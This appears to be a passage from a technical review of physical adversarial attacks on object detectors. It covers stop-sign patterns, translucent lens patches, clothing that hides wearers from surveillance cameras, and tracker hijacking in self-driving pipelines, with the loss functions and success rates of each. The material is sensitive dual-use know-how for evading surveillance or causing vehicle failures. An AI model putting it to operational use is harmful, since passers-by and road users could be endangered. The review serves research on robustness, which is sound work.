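Their objective averages the classification loss over all of Faster R-CNN's region proposals, backgrounds and viewing conditions. The step that removes duplicate proposals has no usable gradient, so at each iteration they ran the detector's first stage, treated the remaining proposals as fixed and optimised the pattern against the second stage.

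Chen and colleagues made three signs to test on Faster R-CNN. The detector was meant to label one "person" and another "sports ball", while the third, untargeted sign was meant to produce any wrong answer. They photographed each sign indoors from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, and counted only detections with at least 30% confidence. Faster R-CNN missed or mislabelled the "person" and "sports ball" signs in 93% of the photographs and the untargeted sign in 73%. Fainter versions of the same patterns worked in only 13% to 53%. Even the strong versions failed at 60 degrees, an angle that the team had not simulated.

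For the outdoor test, they put each sign next to a real one in a parking lot and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 miles per hour, filming from about 200 feet away. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame.

| Sign | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
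| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

All but one of these 1,217 frames count as successes under the content constraint. The real sign beside the altered one rules out poor light or a weak detector as the explanation. However, neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the test amounts to three drives in one parking lot. The setting also matters. Faster R-CNN recognised the untargeted sign in 4 of the 15 indoor photographs, including one from 25 feet with 91% confidence, but never during the drive.

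The signs transferred poorly to other detectors. Six of the seven that the team tried on the indoor photographs found the untargeted sign in all 15 pictures. Results for the "person" sign were mixed, even between two versions of Faster R-CNN. One found it in a single picture and the other in all 15. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses couldn't rely on any of these signs.

### Posters and stickers

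Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster that covered the whole sign and two rectangular stickers at its top and bottom. In early experiments their patterns failed as soon as the sign moved elsewhere in the image, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They then filmed each altered sign from 30 feet away until it left the camera's view. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector returned no stop sign.

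| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, the attack's target | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, transfer only | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The sticker results are notable because stickers leave most of the sign untouched, and Lu and colleagues had failed with patterns of that kind. The stickers stopped working when part of the sign was out of view. In general, the attacks failed when poor light, distance or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering visible. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that an attack under those conditions would have to change the sign's outline.

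Eykholt and colleagues' transfer rates are higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but they aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different confidence thresholds. Eykholt's team used a Faster R-CNN model with a default threshold of 80%, so a stop sign detected with 75% confidence counted as missed, though it would have counted as found at the 30% threshold Chen's team used. Eykholt and colleagues also don't report a detection rate for an unaltered sign filmed under the same conditions, so the pattern may not have caused all of the outdoor misses.

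The distance at which a detector misses a sign also matters. In an earlier account of the project, Robohub's *physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, the researchers reported that both detectors found the sign only from about 3 or 4 feet away, too late for a vehicle to react.

### Tests on newer detectors

The 2018 results apply to detectors that newer models have replaced. Research on road signs has also concentrated on tasks other than detection. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists many attacks on systems that recognise a sign, but few on systems that have to find it first.

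The closest recent comparison is *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector mistakes for road signs. DiffSign succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, across various distances, angles and lighting conditions. This was about 4.9 times the rate of SIB, an older method that optimises individual pixels, which implies about 17% for SIB. Ma and colleagues say that pixel-based patterns fit the model used to design them too closely and so transfer badly to other models, as Chen and colleagues had found. This suggests that the older kind of pattern would struggle against an unfamiliar modern detector, although causing a false detection is a different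 task from hiding a real sign.

Other recent work changes the target or the kind of light. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes patches for traffic lights, made with a smoothness term like the one above. It reports that YOLOv8 was somewhat harder to fool than YOLOv7 and attributes this to better training methods. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) includes attempts to hide signs from YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, with a camera 7 metres away. People can't see near-infrared light, so such an attack could leave a sign looking normal to a driver. Strong digital results are poor evidence for any of these methods because, according to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, earlier research had shown that such results can collapse in physical tests.

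### A sticker on the camera lens

An attacker can also leave the sign alone and alter the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) introduced this approach against classifiers, using a printed sticker that reduced one classifier's accuracy to 27% on real video. *The Translucent Patch*, by Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, extended it to detectors. Every sign stays readable to people, so the content check is trivial.

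Their patch is a piece of transparent film, 0.6 by 0.33 inches, printed with blurred, coloured ovals. At each pixel, the camera records a mixture:

new pixel = original · (1 − α) + patch colour · α

Here α is the opacity of the patch at that point. The attack adjusts the position, size, slant and colour of the ovals. Its loss penalises confident stop-sign detections, accurate stop-sign boxes, unprintable colours, and any change in the detector's confidence about other objects. It needs no smoothness term, because the ovals are smooth by design.

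Zolfi and colleagues tested the patch by pointing a webcam at a screen that showed driving videos. The patch hid 42.3% of the stop signs from YOLOv5 and 21.5% of the other objects. A patch with randomly chosen ovals hid 20.6% of the stop signs and 19.3% of the other objects. About half of the effect on stop signs could therefore come from having any film with ovals on the lens. The optimised patch was still selective, because it hid many more stop signs than the random one but hardly more of the other objects. In most scenes the detector did find the stop sign, but very late.

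The patch transferred better than the printed signs. Zolfi and colleagues optimised it only against YOLOv5, but in digital tests it reduced average precision for stop signs from 95.2 to 52.7 on YOLOv5 and from 94.3 to 54.5 on Faster R-CNN.

A printed sign can affect every passing car with a vulnerable detector. A lens patch affects only one car, but it does so at every stop sign that car passes. To place the patch, the attacker needs access to the camera, for example through its supply chain.

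### Does the attacker have to use a particular sign?

An attacker who wants to cause a crash at one intersection has the existing sign as a starting point. If people must still be able to read that sign, the attack is content-preserving. The attack is content-constrained if the attacker can put up any stop sign, because there is then no starting point. This second attacker can choose the sign's size, material and position, and could place it in front of dark trees, where the third pattern of Lu and colleagues worked best.

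Attackers in the 2017 and 2018 experiments had less freedom than a content-constrained attacker would. All three teams began with a standard stop sign, and Chen's team also kept its shape and lettering unchanged. Their success rates may therefore understate what such an attacker could do against the same detectors.

An attacker who doesn't care which intersection is affected can also look for an ordinary sign that the detector already misses.

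Chen and colleagues say that a person would probably notice their patterns and that a trained person might even guess what the patterns are for. This is acceptable for an attack that has to work only once, but one that has to last for weeks must also avoid alarming the people who maintain the road.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues object that a saboteur doesn't need the sign to stay readable. Designing an adversarial pattern takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not work on the detector in a real car. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes neither and always works, regardless of the light, viewing angle or detector. Signs also fall over on their own, so self-driving cars must be able to cope with missing ones.

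A knocked-over sign is not an adversarial example in the terms used here, because the payload is absent and the detector is right not to report it. But the saboteur still achieves their goal. Gilmer and colleagues see an easier route that involves no labelling error as evidence that adversarial examples may not capture the real security problem.

One reply is that a readable sign may stay in place for longer. Human drivers would still stop at it, so there might be no complaints and no repair, whereas a missing sign endangers everyone and somebody is likely to report it. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. However, the stop-sign experiments did not measure how long an altered sign would survive. Chen and colleagues reproduce photographs of real stop signs with stickers and graffiti, which shows that such signs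 exist but not how long they stay up. Ma and colleagues say instead that routine inspections would easily find stickers on a sign, but they don't measure this either.

Another reply is that an attacker can design a pattern once and use it on many signs. The evidence for this is good as long as the detector stays the same. Lu and colleagues' patterns worked digitally on videos that were not used to design them, and each of Chen's strong patterns worked both indoors and in the parking lot. The evidence is much weaker if the cars use different detectors, as the transfer tests show.

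Reusing a pattern doesn't by itself make altering a sign as quick as putting a bag over it, because the attacker still has to print and mount every copy. Chen and colleagues needed more than 30 minutes to print some of their signs. Suppose a pattern takes 100 hours to design and each copy takes an hour to print and mount. Over 100 signs, that is two hours per sign, while a bag might take five minutes. But if the altered sign stayed up for 100 days and the bag for one, the altered sign would take about 1.2 minutes of work for each day it was effective, and the bag would take five. The case for the readable sign therefore depends mainly on how long it would go unrepaired, and there is no evidence on that.

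## Can a person in plain view be missed by a detector?

A detector can miss a person in plain view at close range if the person's clothing has a pattern optimised against that detector. In tests published between 2019 and 2022, detectors missed people in such clothes in roughly half to nine tenths of the frames or photographs. The patterns worked less well from the side or from several metres away, and many failed against other detectors. Patterns that also had to look ordinary were less effective.

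### A person as the payload

The payload here is a human body, which is physically present however anyone judges the image. A burglar who has to pass a camera also has no starting image to modify, and can choose the clothes, the pose and the moment. If an automatic detector is the only observer, the clothes can be as strange as the burglar likes. The situation is nearly the same when an alarm calls a guard only after detecting a person, since the guard has no reason to look if the detector misses the burglar.

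The person's body must stay visible, but a large patch covers part of it. A fair test therefore has to compare an optimised pattern with a plain or random one of the same size.

Suppose a person's box measures 120 by 300 pixels in a 416 by 416 image. A patch that covers 20% of the box takes up 7,200 pixels, or about 4% of the image. The attacker can give those pixels any printable colour but can't change the other 96%. YOLOv2, the detector that most of these experiments attacked, divides an image of this size into 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes in each. About 35 cells lie inside the person's box, so the patch has to suppress up to 175 candidate boxes.

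A patch looks smaller the farther the person is from the camera. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) found in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* that the person boxes in INRIA, a set of 902 pedestrian photographs used in several of these experiments, took up between 0.2% and 44.8% of the image. A patch scaled in proportion to the smallest person would have about 70 pixels.

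### A patch held in front of the body

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a square pattern, about 40 cm across, for a person to hold in front of the body. People are harder to hide than stop signs because their clothes, build and poses vary, and they have no fixed spot for a pattern. The team therefore ran YOLOv2 on the INRIA photographs and placed the pattern at the same relative position in every "person" box. They varied its angle, size, brightness and contrast, as in expectation over transformation, and adjusted it to reduce this loss:

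L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_nps and L_tv, weighted by α and β, are printability and smoothness terms like those in the road-sign attacks. L_obj is the highest score the detector gives to any candidate. The team tried three versions of this score: objectness, the probability of the class "person", and the product of the two.

The digital tests used other INRIA photographs and counted only people whom YOLOv2 had found before a patch was added. YOLOv2 still found 87.1% of them with a patch of random noise, 77.6% with the patch designed to lower class probability, 39.3% with the one designed to lower the product of class probability and objectness, and 26.5% with the one designed to lower only objectness. The objectness patch therefore hid about 74% of people, compared with 13% for random noise, so covering part of the body explains little of its effect.

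Lowering the class probability tended to change the label instead of removing the box. One pattern looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected a teddy bear. This kind of pattern is less likely to work on a detector without a teddy bear class.

Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch. They report that it worked quite well if the person held it in the right position, but they give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

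### A T-shirt that creases

Unlike cardboard, a shirt creases as its wearer moves. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used the code from Thys and colleagues to make a pattern and printed it on a T-shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames.

To model the creases, the team filmed people in a shirt with a printed checkerboard and tracked its corners from frame to frame. They then fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for how far each point on the shirt moves:

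Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ_i c_i · U(‖p_i − p‖), where U(r) = r² log r

Here p is a point with coordinates φ and ψ, the p_i are the tracked corners, and Δ is the point's horizontal or vertical movement. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole shirt, and the sum adds local bending around the corners. During optimisation, the algorithm bent the pattern in these ways and changed the light, size and angle. Xu and colleagues also replaced the printability score with a model of how each colour looks after printing, fitted to 960 pairs of colours.

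The patterns were designed using 2,003 frames from 40 videos. For YOLOv2, the loss was the highest "person" score of any box. For Faster R-CNN, the loss pushed every box towards the class "background". The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer.

| Test | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, with creases modelled | 74% | 61% |
| Digital, without | 48% | 34% |
| Printed shirt, with creases modelled | 57% | 47% |
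| Printed shirt, without | 37% | 26% |

Each digital frame also showed a second person in ordinary clothes, and an attack counted only if the detector found that person. This excluded frames in which the detector would have missed anyone, whatever they wore. But the detection threshold was fairly high, so a wearer detected with 65% confidence counted as missed.

The printed shirt kept YOLOv2 from detecting its wearer in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. It worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees to the side, but much less well at 30 degrees. Sitting down reduced its success to 32%, because the pose hid part of the pattern. A busy background mattered less, and the shirt still worked in 54% of frames at a crowded crossroads.

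*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports higher rates for printed clothes designed to account for the body's curves as well as wrinkles. YOLOv2 missed up to 100% of people standing still and 77% of people moving. The same attack reached only 86.56% in digital tests, so the stationary test was probably easy.

### Plain patches as a control

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, provide the best evidence on how much of the effect comes from covering the body. They optimised patterns on 10,000 photographs from COCO, using a loss that includes every candidate box:

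L = E[Σ_i max(S_i + 1, 0)²]

S_i is the detector's score for candidate i, and a positive score counts as a detection. As with the loss used against ad blockers, candidates whose scores are already low enough, here below −1, have no effect. E is the average over photographs and viewing conditions.

The table shows average precision for the class "person" in digital tests. A lower figure means that the patch hid people better.

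| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Random colours | 52.0 | 70.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Optimised against YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Optimised against YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Optimised against Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

A grey rectangle alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 32 points, more than half of the 61-point drop caused by the strongest pattern. A test without this control would therefore have greatly exaggerated the effect of the optimisation. For YOLOv2, the grey rectangle accounted for only 30% of the drop.

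The YOLOv2 pattern also hid people from Faster R-CNN slightly better than the pattern optimised against Faster R-CNN. This is another hardness inversion, and it suggests that the optimisation against Faster R-CNN did not find the most effective pattern.

Wu and colleagues then took 630 photographs with printed posters at 15 places. As an extra control, they held the YOLOv2 poster upside down. It performed poorly, so the detectors were responding to details in the pattern and not just to a busy, colourful rectangle. The posters worked less well than the digital patches, and the Faster R-CNN model in the table was hardly affected.

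To find out why, the team made "paper dolls" by printing photographs of people and dressing them in small paper patches, then photographed the result. The printing was very accurate and the paper lay flat, yet the patches worked only slightly better than the posters. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the loss in effectiveness between digital and physical tests comes from pixelation, compression and image processing in the camera.

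Wu and colleagues also printed patterns on sweatshirts and photographed a wearer at ten places. Patterns made to fool YOLOv2 succeeded against it about 50% of the time but did not transfer well to other detectors. The detector FCOS had often missed people behind posters, but it usually detected the person wearing the sweatshirts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sweatshirts looked more like the clothes in FCOS's training images than the posters did.

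Wu and colleagues found that modelling the creases made the patterns less effective, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found. Wu's team think random warping made the optimisation too difficult. Xu's team took their warps from films of a real shirt, which may have given the algorithm a narrower and more realistic range. Neither team tested the other's version, so this explanation is a guess.

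### A texture for every viewing angle

A patch on the chest is of little use if the camera sees the wearer from the side. Covering the shirt with copies of the patch helps only partly, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a texture in which any piece of the right size works as a patch.

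The method has two stages. The first trains a network that turns random numbers into texture. Every layer applies the same operation at every position, so the network can produce cloth of any size, and a piece from one place is as effective on average as a piece from another. Training minimizes the average confidence of the detector's boxes, plus a smoothness term and a term that keeps the network from always producing the same pattern.

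The team then keeps the network unchanged and searches for the small block of input numbers that gives the most effective texture. The algorithm treats the block's left edge as joined to its right edge and its top as joined to its bottom, so copies of the block fit together without seams.

In digital tests on INRIA, random pieces of this texture reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 100 to 36.2. Random pieces of a tiled patch by Thys and colleagues reduced it only to 82.7, and a random texture reduced it to 96.3.

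For the physical test, a tailor sewed clothes from printed polyester. Three people wore them and turned in a full circle, 2 metres from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors. The team took 192 frames for each garment and averaged the success rate over nine detection thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so that the result would not depend on a single convenient threshold.

| Detector | Optimised texture | Random texture |
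|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3% | 8.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 70.1% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0% | 0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 85.5% | 0% |

These figures are strong evidence that the pattern itself hid the wearers, since ordinary colourful clothes almost never did. For the YOLOv3 result, however, the team halved the size of the video frames before giving them to the detector, which someone walking past a real camera couldn't do. YOLOv3 detects large, medium and small objects through separate branches. The texture mainly fooled the medium branch, and the people in the full-size frames were too large for it.

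Against YOLOv2, the clothes worked almost every time from the front and back but less well from the side, where less cloth was visible. A dress succeeded 89.3% of the time, a T-shirt 77.1% and a skirt 28.7%. The T-shirt's success rate fell from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at 7 metres, which is still close for many security cameras.

The sample is also small, with only three wearers, all in their twenties. As with the stop-sign videos, the 192 frames amount to far fewer independent tests. Nguyen and colleagues describe real-world evaluation as exceptionally costly, which helps explain why the physical tests are so limited.

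### Unfamiliar detectors

Somebody who walks past a security camera usually doesn't know which detector it uses and can't see its output. Whether the pattern printed on their clothes fools unfamiliar detectors therefore matters more than whether it fools the one used to design it. The table shows how often detectors missed people in printed clothes.

| Clothing | Detector used in design | Other detectors | Comparison |
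|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts, Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 57%, Faster R-CNN 47% | 10% to 13%, digital only | Other optimised patterns |
| Sweatshirts, Wu and colleagues | YOLOv2, about 50% | Low | Other optimised patterns, ordinary clothes |
| YOLOv2 T-shirt, Hu, Huang and colleagues | 74.3% | YOLOv3 52.6%, RetinaNet 18.2%, Faster R-CNN 0% | Random texture: 8.7% on YOLOv2, 0% on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN |
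| Faster R-CNN T-shirt, Hu, Huang and colleagues | 93.0% | RetinaNet 90.0%, YOLOv2 61.7%, YOLOv3 23.7% | Same random texture |

The 10% to 13% rate that Xu and colleagues report is hard to interpret because they mainly compared their pattern with other optimised patterns. An ordinary printed T-shirt might have done as well. The evidence for transfer from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv2 is much stronger, because the random texture succeeded only 8.7% of the time.

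Patterns also transferred differently between detectors in digital and physical tests. In the digital comparison by Wu and colleagues, the YOLOv2 pattern was the most effective in the table against Faster R-CNN. On real clothes, the YOLOv2 texture by Hu, Huang and colleagues never fooled Faster R-CNN, while the Faster R-CNN texture often fooled YOLOv2. The two teams used different patterns and measures, which may explain some of this. But the YOLOv2 sweatshirts made by Wu and colleagues also transferred badly, so fooling an unfamiliar detector in a digital test is weak evidence that printed clothes will fool it.

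An attacker can also optimise a pattern against several detectors at once. When Xu and colleagues did this with YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, minimising the average of the two losses gave digital success rates of 60% and 32%. Giving more weight to whichever detector the pattern was evading less well changed the rates to 53% and 47%. This helps an attacker who can list the likely detectors, but Xu and colleagues did not report how the combined pattern performed on a third one. In the digital tests by Wu and colleagues, patterns optimised against several detectors did better than those optimised against Faster R-CNN alone but worse than the YOLO patterns.

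The pattern doesn't have to be on the person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can sit anywhere in the image and make the detector miss every object. It reduced YOLO's mean average precision from 65.70% to 0.02%, though this figure is for the model used to optimise the patch. A content-constrained attacker could put such a patch on a wall, for example.

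### Clothes that have to look ordinary

Hu, Kung and colleagues point out that bright, strange patterns could get an attacker caught before the attack begins. If a guard or passer-by is also watching, the detector must miss the person in view and the person's clothes must look normal. That second requirement moves the attack into the non-suspicious setting.

To meet this extra demand, Hu, Kung and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network whose job is to spot fakes. The generator turns a list of numbers, z, into a picture, such as one of a dog. The attack adjusts z instead of the pixels, to reduce

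L = L_det + 0.1 · L_tv

where L_det is the highest product of objectness and "person" probability among the boxes. The algorithm keeps every number in z between −τ and τ. A larger τ allows stronger attacks but less realistic pictures.

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, which creates pictures by removing noise in steps. In each round, the algorithm adds noise to the current patch, removes that noise using a text prompt as a guide, and adjusts the result to lower the detector's score. The prompt keeps the picture recognisable. When the team dropped it during optimisation, the patch lost its natural appearance.

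They also measured how much this appearance weakens the patch's effect on the detector. In the digital tests below, the detector scores 100 on photographs without a patch. The conspicuous patch is the one by Thys and colleagues.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | YOLOv5-small | YOLOv7-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 75.5 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 48.8 |
| Natural picture, not optimised | 62.7 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 59.1 |
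| Conspicuous, optimised against YOLOv2 | 2.7 | 39.4 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 20.8 |
| Natural, optimised against YOLOv2 | 11.6 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 39.0 |
| Natural, optimised against the detector in each column | 11.6 | 37.8 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 25.3 |

Natural-looking patches were about 9 points less effective than conspicuous ones on YOLOv2, and between 13 and 24 points less effective on detectors that were not used to design them. On YOLOv7-tiny, the conspicuous patch optimised against YOLOv2 worked better than a natural patch optimised against YOLOv7-tiny itself. Comparison with the unoptimised picture shows that natural patches still did much more than cover the body, but this advantage could vanish on a detector they were not optimised against. One GAN patch, optimised against YOLOv4-tiny, left Faster R-CNN at 60.0, compared with 61.5 for plain grey. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based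 Smart Systems* (2023) also notes a trade-off between naturalness and strength in GAN-based attacks, and describes a later method, AdvART, that aims to avoid it by imitating paintings.

The exact loss of effectiveness depends on the test. Hu, Kung and colleagues report that the conspicuous patch reduced YOLOv2's score to 2.13 on INRIA, whereas Hu, Huang and colleagues report 35.2 on the same photographs. The first test showed the patch facing straight ahead with no further changes, while the second also varied its size, brightness and contrast and warped it. The low figures in the table above may therefore overstate how well a patch would work in the real world.

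Lin, Chu and colleagues printed their patch on T-shirts and filmed two people about 2 metres from a webcam. Mean average precision for the wearers fell to 23.3% indoors and 22.7% outdoors.

The researchers also asked 114 people whether various patches looked natural. Their own received 69% positive votes, the GAN patches 14% and the conspicuous patch by Thys and colleagues less than 3%. But the participants judged pictures, not people wearing them. Many ordinary clothes have loud abstract prints, so a conspicuous patch might look less suspicious on a sweatshirt than in a picture. A realistic dog could still attract attention if it covered the whole chest.

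### Newer detectors and infrared cameras

The newest detector in these experiments, YOLOv7, dates from 2022, and Lin, Chu and colleagues tested only its smallest version, so their results are weak evidence about the larger detectors of 2026. They do show that a transformer, Deformable DETR, was vulnerable to patches in digital tests. The 2026 patch attack that worked on YOLOS, another transformer, needs the detector's output scores, which a passer-by wouldn't have.

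A thermal infrared camera records the heat that people and objects give off. Ink has nearly the same temperature as the cloth around it, so a printed pattern should be almost invisible to such a camera, and an attacker would need to change the pattern of heat instead. Hu, Huang and colleagues cite an example by Zhu and colleagues (2021), *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*.

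Many security cameras instead light the scene with near-infrared at night and record the reflection. Dyes that look different in daylight can reflect similar amounts of this light, so a pattern that works by day might fade after dark. The clothing tests used ordinary colour cameras, so their success rates don't apply to either kind of infrared camera.

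## Does a missed detection change what the whole system does?

A missed detection often doesn't change what the system does, because most systems give a detector many chances to find an object and remember what it found earlier. In one set of simulations, cars stopped at every stop sign that carried a published adversarial pattern, though redesigned patterns often made them drive through. When researchers tried such patterns on four commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed. Web filters have less of this protection because many judge a picture or page only once.

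### From a box to the brakes

A detection pipeline consists of a detector and the cameras, other sensors, tracking and decision rules used with it. In a self-driving car, the detector returns a list of boxes for every video frame, perhaps 30 times a second. A tracker links the boxes that seem to show the same object and records the object's position and velocity in a track. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will be in the next frame and corrects the prediction with the new box. The software that plans the car's route and speed uses the tracks rather than the boxes.

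*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two thresholds that trackers rely on. A tracker starts a track only after the detector finds the object in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes the track only after R consecutive frames without a matching box. One recommended setting for video at 30 frames per second is H = 6 and R = 60, so the system keeps an object's track for two seconds after the detector loses the object.

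How many misses are dangerous depends on the tracker, the distance and the speed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 60% chance of a miss, 14 misses in a row would happen less than 0.1% of the time, compared with about 23% if the chance were 90%.

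### Three detections in five frames

Suppose an attack makes a detector miss a pedestrian in 75% of frames, so that each frame detects the pedestrian with probability 0.25. The tracker starts a track if it gets at least 3 detections in a window of 5 frames. The probability of this in one window is

10 · 0.25³ · 0.75² + 5 · 0.25⁴ · 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1035

or about 10%. Over ten separate windows, which take less than two seconds at 30 frames per second, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.1035)¹⁰, or about 66%. An attack with a 75% success rate per frame would therefore keep the pedestrian out of the tracker for those two seconds only about a third of the time.

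The tracker's rule matters as much as the detector. If the tracker instead required six consecutive detections, the same detector would start a track within the same 50 frames less than 1% of the time.

These calculations assume that each frame's result is independent of the others. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call this assumption unrealistic, because detections close together in time are highly correlated. Consecutive frames show the same object from nearly the same angle in nearly the same light, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause another. In the extreme case, the detector would find the pedestrian in every frame of 25% of approaches and in no frame of the rest. It would still detect the pedestrian in 25% of frames on average, but the tracker would start a track in only 25% of approaches, however many windows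 it had.

Correlation between misses also affects when a tracker should drop an object. Motro and Ghosh describe a car that a lidar-based detector lost for three time steps, probably because it was distant and black surfaces absorb the laser light. Before that, the tracker had put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. If it treated the misses as independent, with a 5% chance of missing a real car at each step, that probability would fall to 11%. If it allowed for objects that stay undetectable for a while, the probability would fall only to 87.5%.

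An average over frames can therefore hide the most important information. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that losing an object for one long interval may matter more than the average error over the same period. The relationship between single-frame errors and dangerous sequences of errors also changes with driving conditions. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe, uses a separate formula for each set of conditions.

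### Moving a track instead of erasing it

Jia and colleagues point out that, under the recommended setting, an attack that only erases boxes must succeed for 60 consecutive frames to remove a tracked object. They translate this into a success rate of more than 98%, which no published attack had reached. If frames are independent, even that rate understates the difficulty, because an attack that worked in 59 of every 60 frames would succeed 60 times in a row only about 36% of the time. But the 60-frame requirement applies to objects the system is already tracking. The system may never start tracking a sign that carries a pattern from the moment it comes into view, since the attack then only has to prevent a run of six consecutive detections, which is much easier than causing 60 consecutive misses.

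Tracker hijacking is an attack that exploits the tracker's error correction. It erases the object's real box and creates a false one slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the predicted position, so the tracker matches it to the existing track and estimates that the object is moving sideways. By the time the attack stops, the track may have drifted too far to match the real object. The tracker can then keep the false track for up to R frames and ignore the real object until the detector has found it for H frames.

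The team tested this with the detector YOLOv3 on 20 driving clips, hand-picked from 100 random ones. Hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average and worked nearly every time with three. An attack that only erased boxes succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for R frames.

In one scenario, a parked car appears to pull out, and the false track lasts two seconds, long enough to cause an emergency stop. In another, the car ahead disappears from the tracker for 0.2 seconds. At 30 mph a car travels about 2.7 metres in that time, so this would cause a crash only if the safety margin were very small. The team did not simulate the driving that followed. They changed the recorded video digitally and used the tracker's current predictions to place the false box, which would be hard to do with a printed pattern. *ControlLoc* (2024) proposes a physical version of hijacking.

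Some newer trackers carry learned information about each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports that simulated physical effects such as blur and noise lowered the score of one such tracker, MOTR, by 36 points on a measure of how well it links objects over time. More robust trackers lost 8 to 9 points. The attacks did more damage in crowded scenes, where people often block one another from view.

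### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published sign attacks make a car break traffic rules. They printed stop signs with patterns from RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE (2022). They filmed the signs from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. A driving simulator then dropped detections at random to match the measured rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a route planner and speed and steering controls. The simulated car approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph, ten times for each combination.

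The car never ran a stop sign, although the patterns made the detectors miss the sign in 41% to 71% of cases. The only pattern and detector combination outside that range was SIB against Faster R-CNN, at 5%. The attacks mostly worked at distances that mattered little for stopping. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, but YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

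The highest success rate, 71.2% for RP2 against YOLOv2, also overstates the pattern's effect. It is an average over all nine ranges, and YOLOv2 could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Over the same ranges, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time on average, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

### Patterns designed for the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how the patterns were optimised. Earlier methods gave equal weight to every size at which the sign might appear in the image. But a sign's size in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car driving at constant speed records a number of frames at each size proportional to 1/s². For example, it records four times as many frames with the sign about 30 pixels wide as with the sign about 60 pixels wide. The new method, SysAdv, weights the sizes in these proportions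 and leaves out distances at which the car can no longer stop in time or the detector couldn't find the sign anyway.

The table shows how often the simulated car ran the sign, leaving out speeds at which it also ran an unaltered one.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
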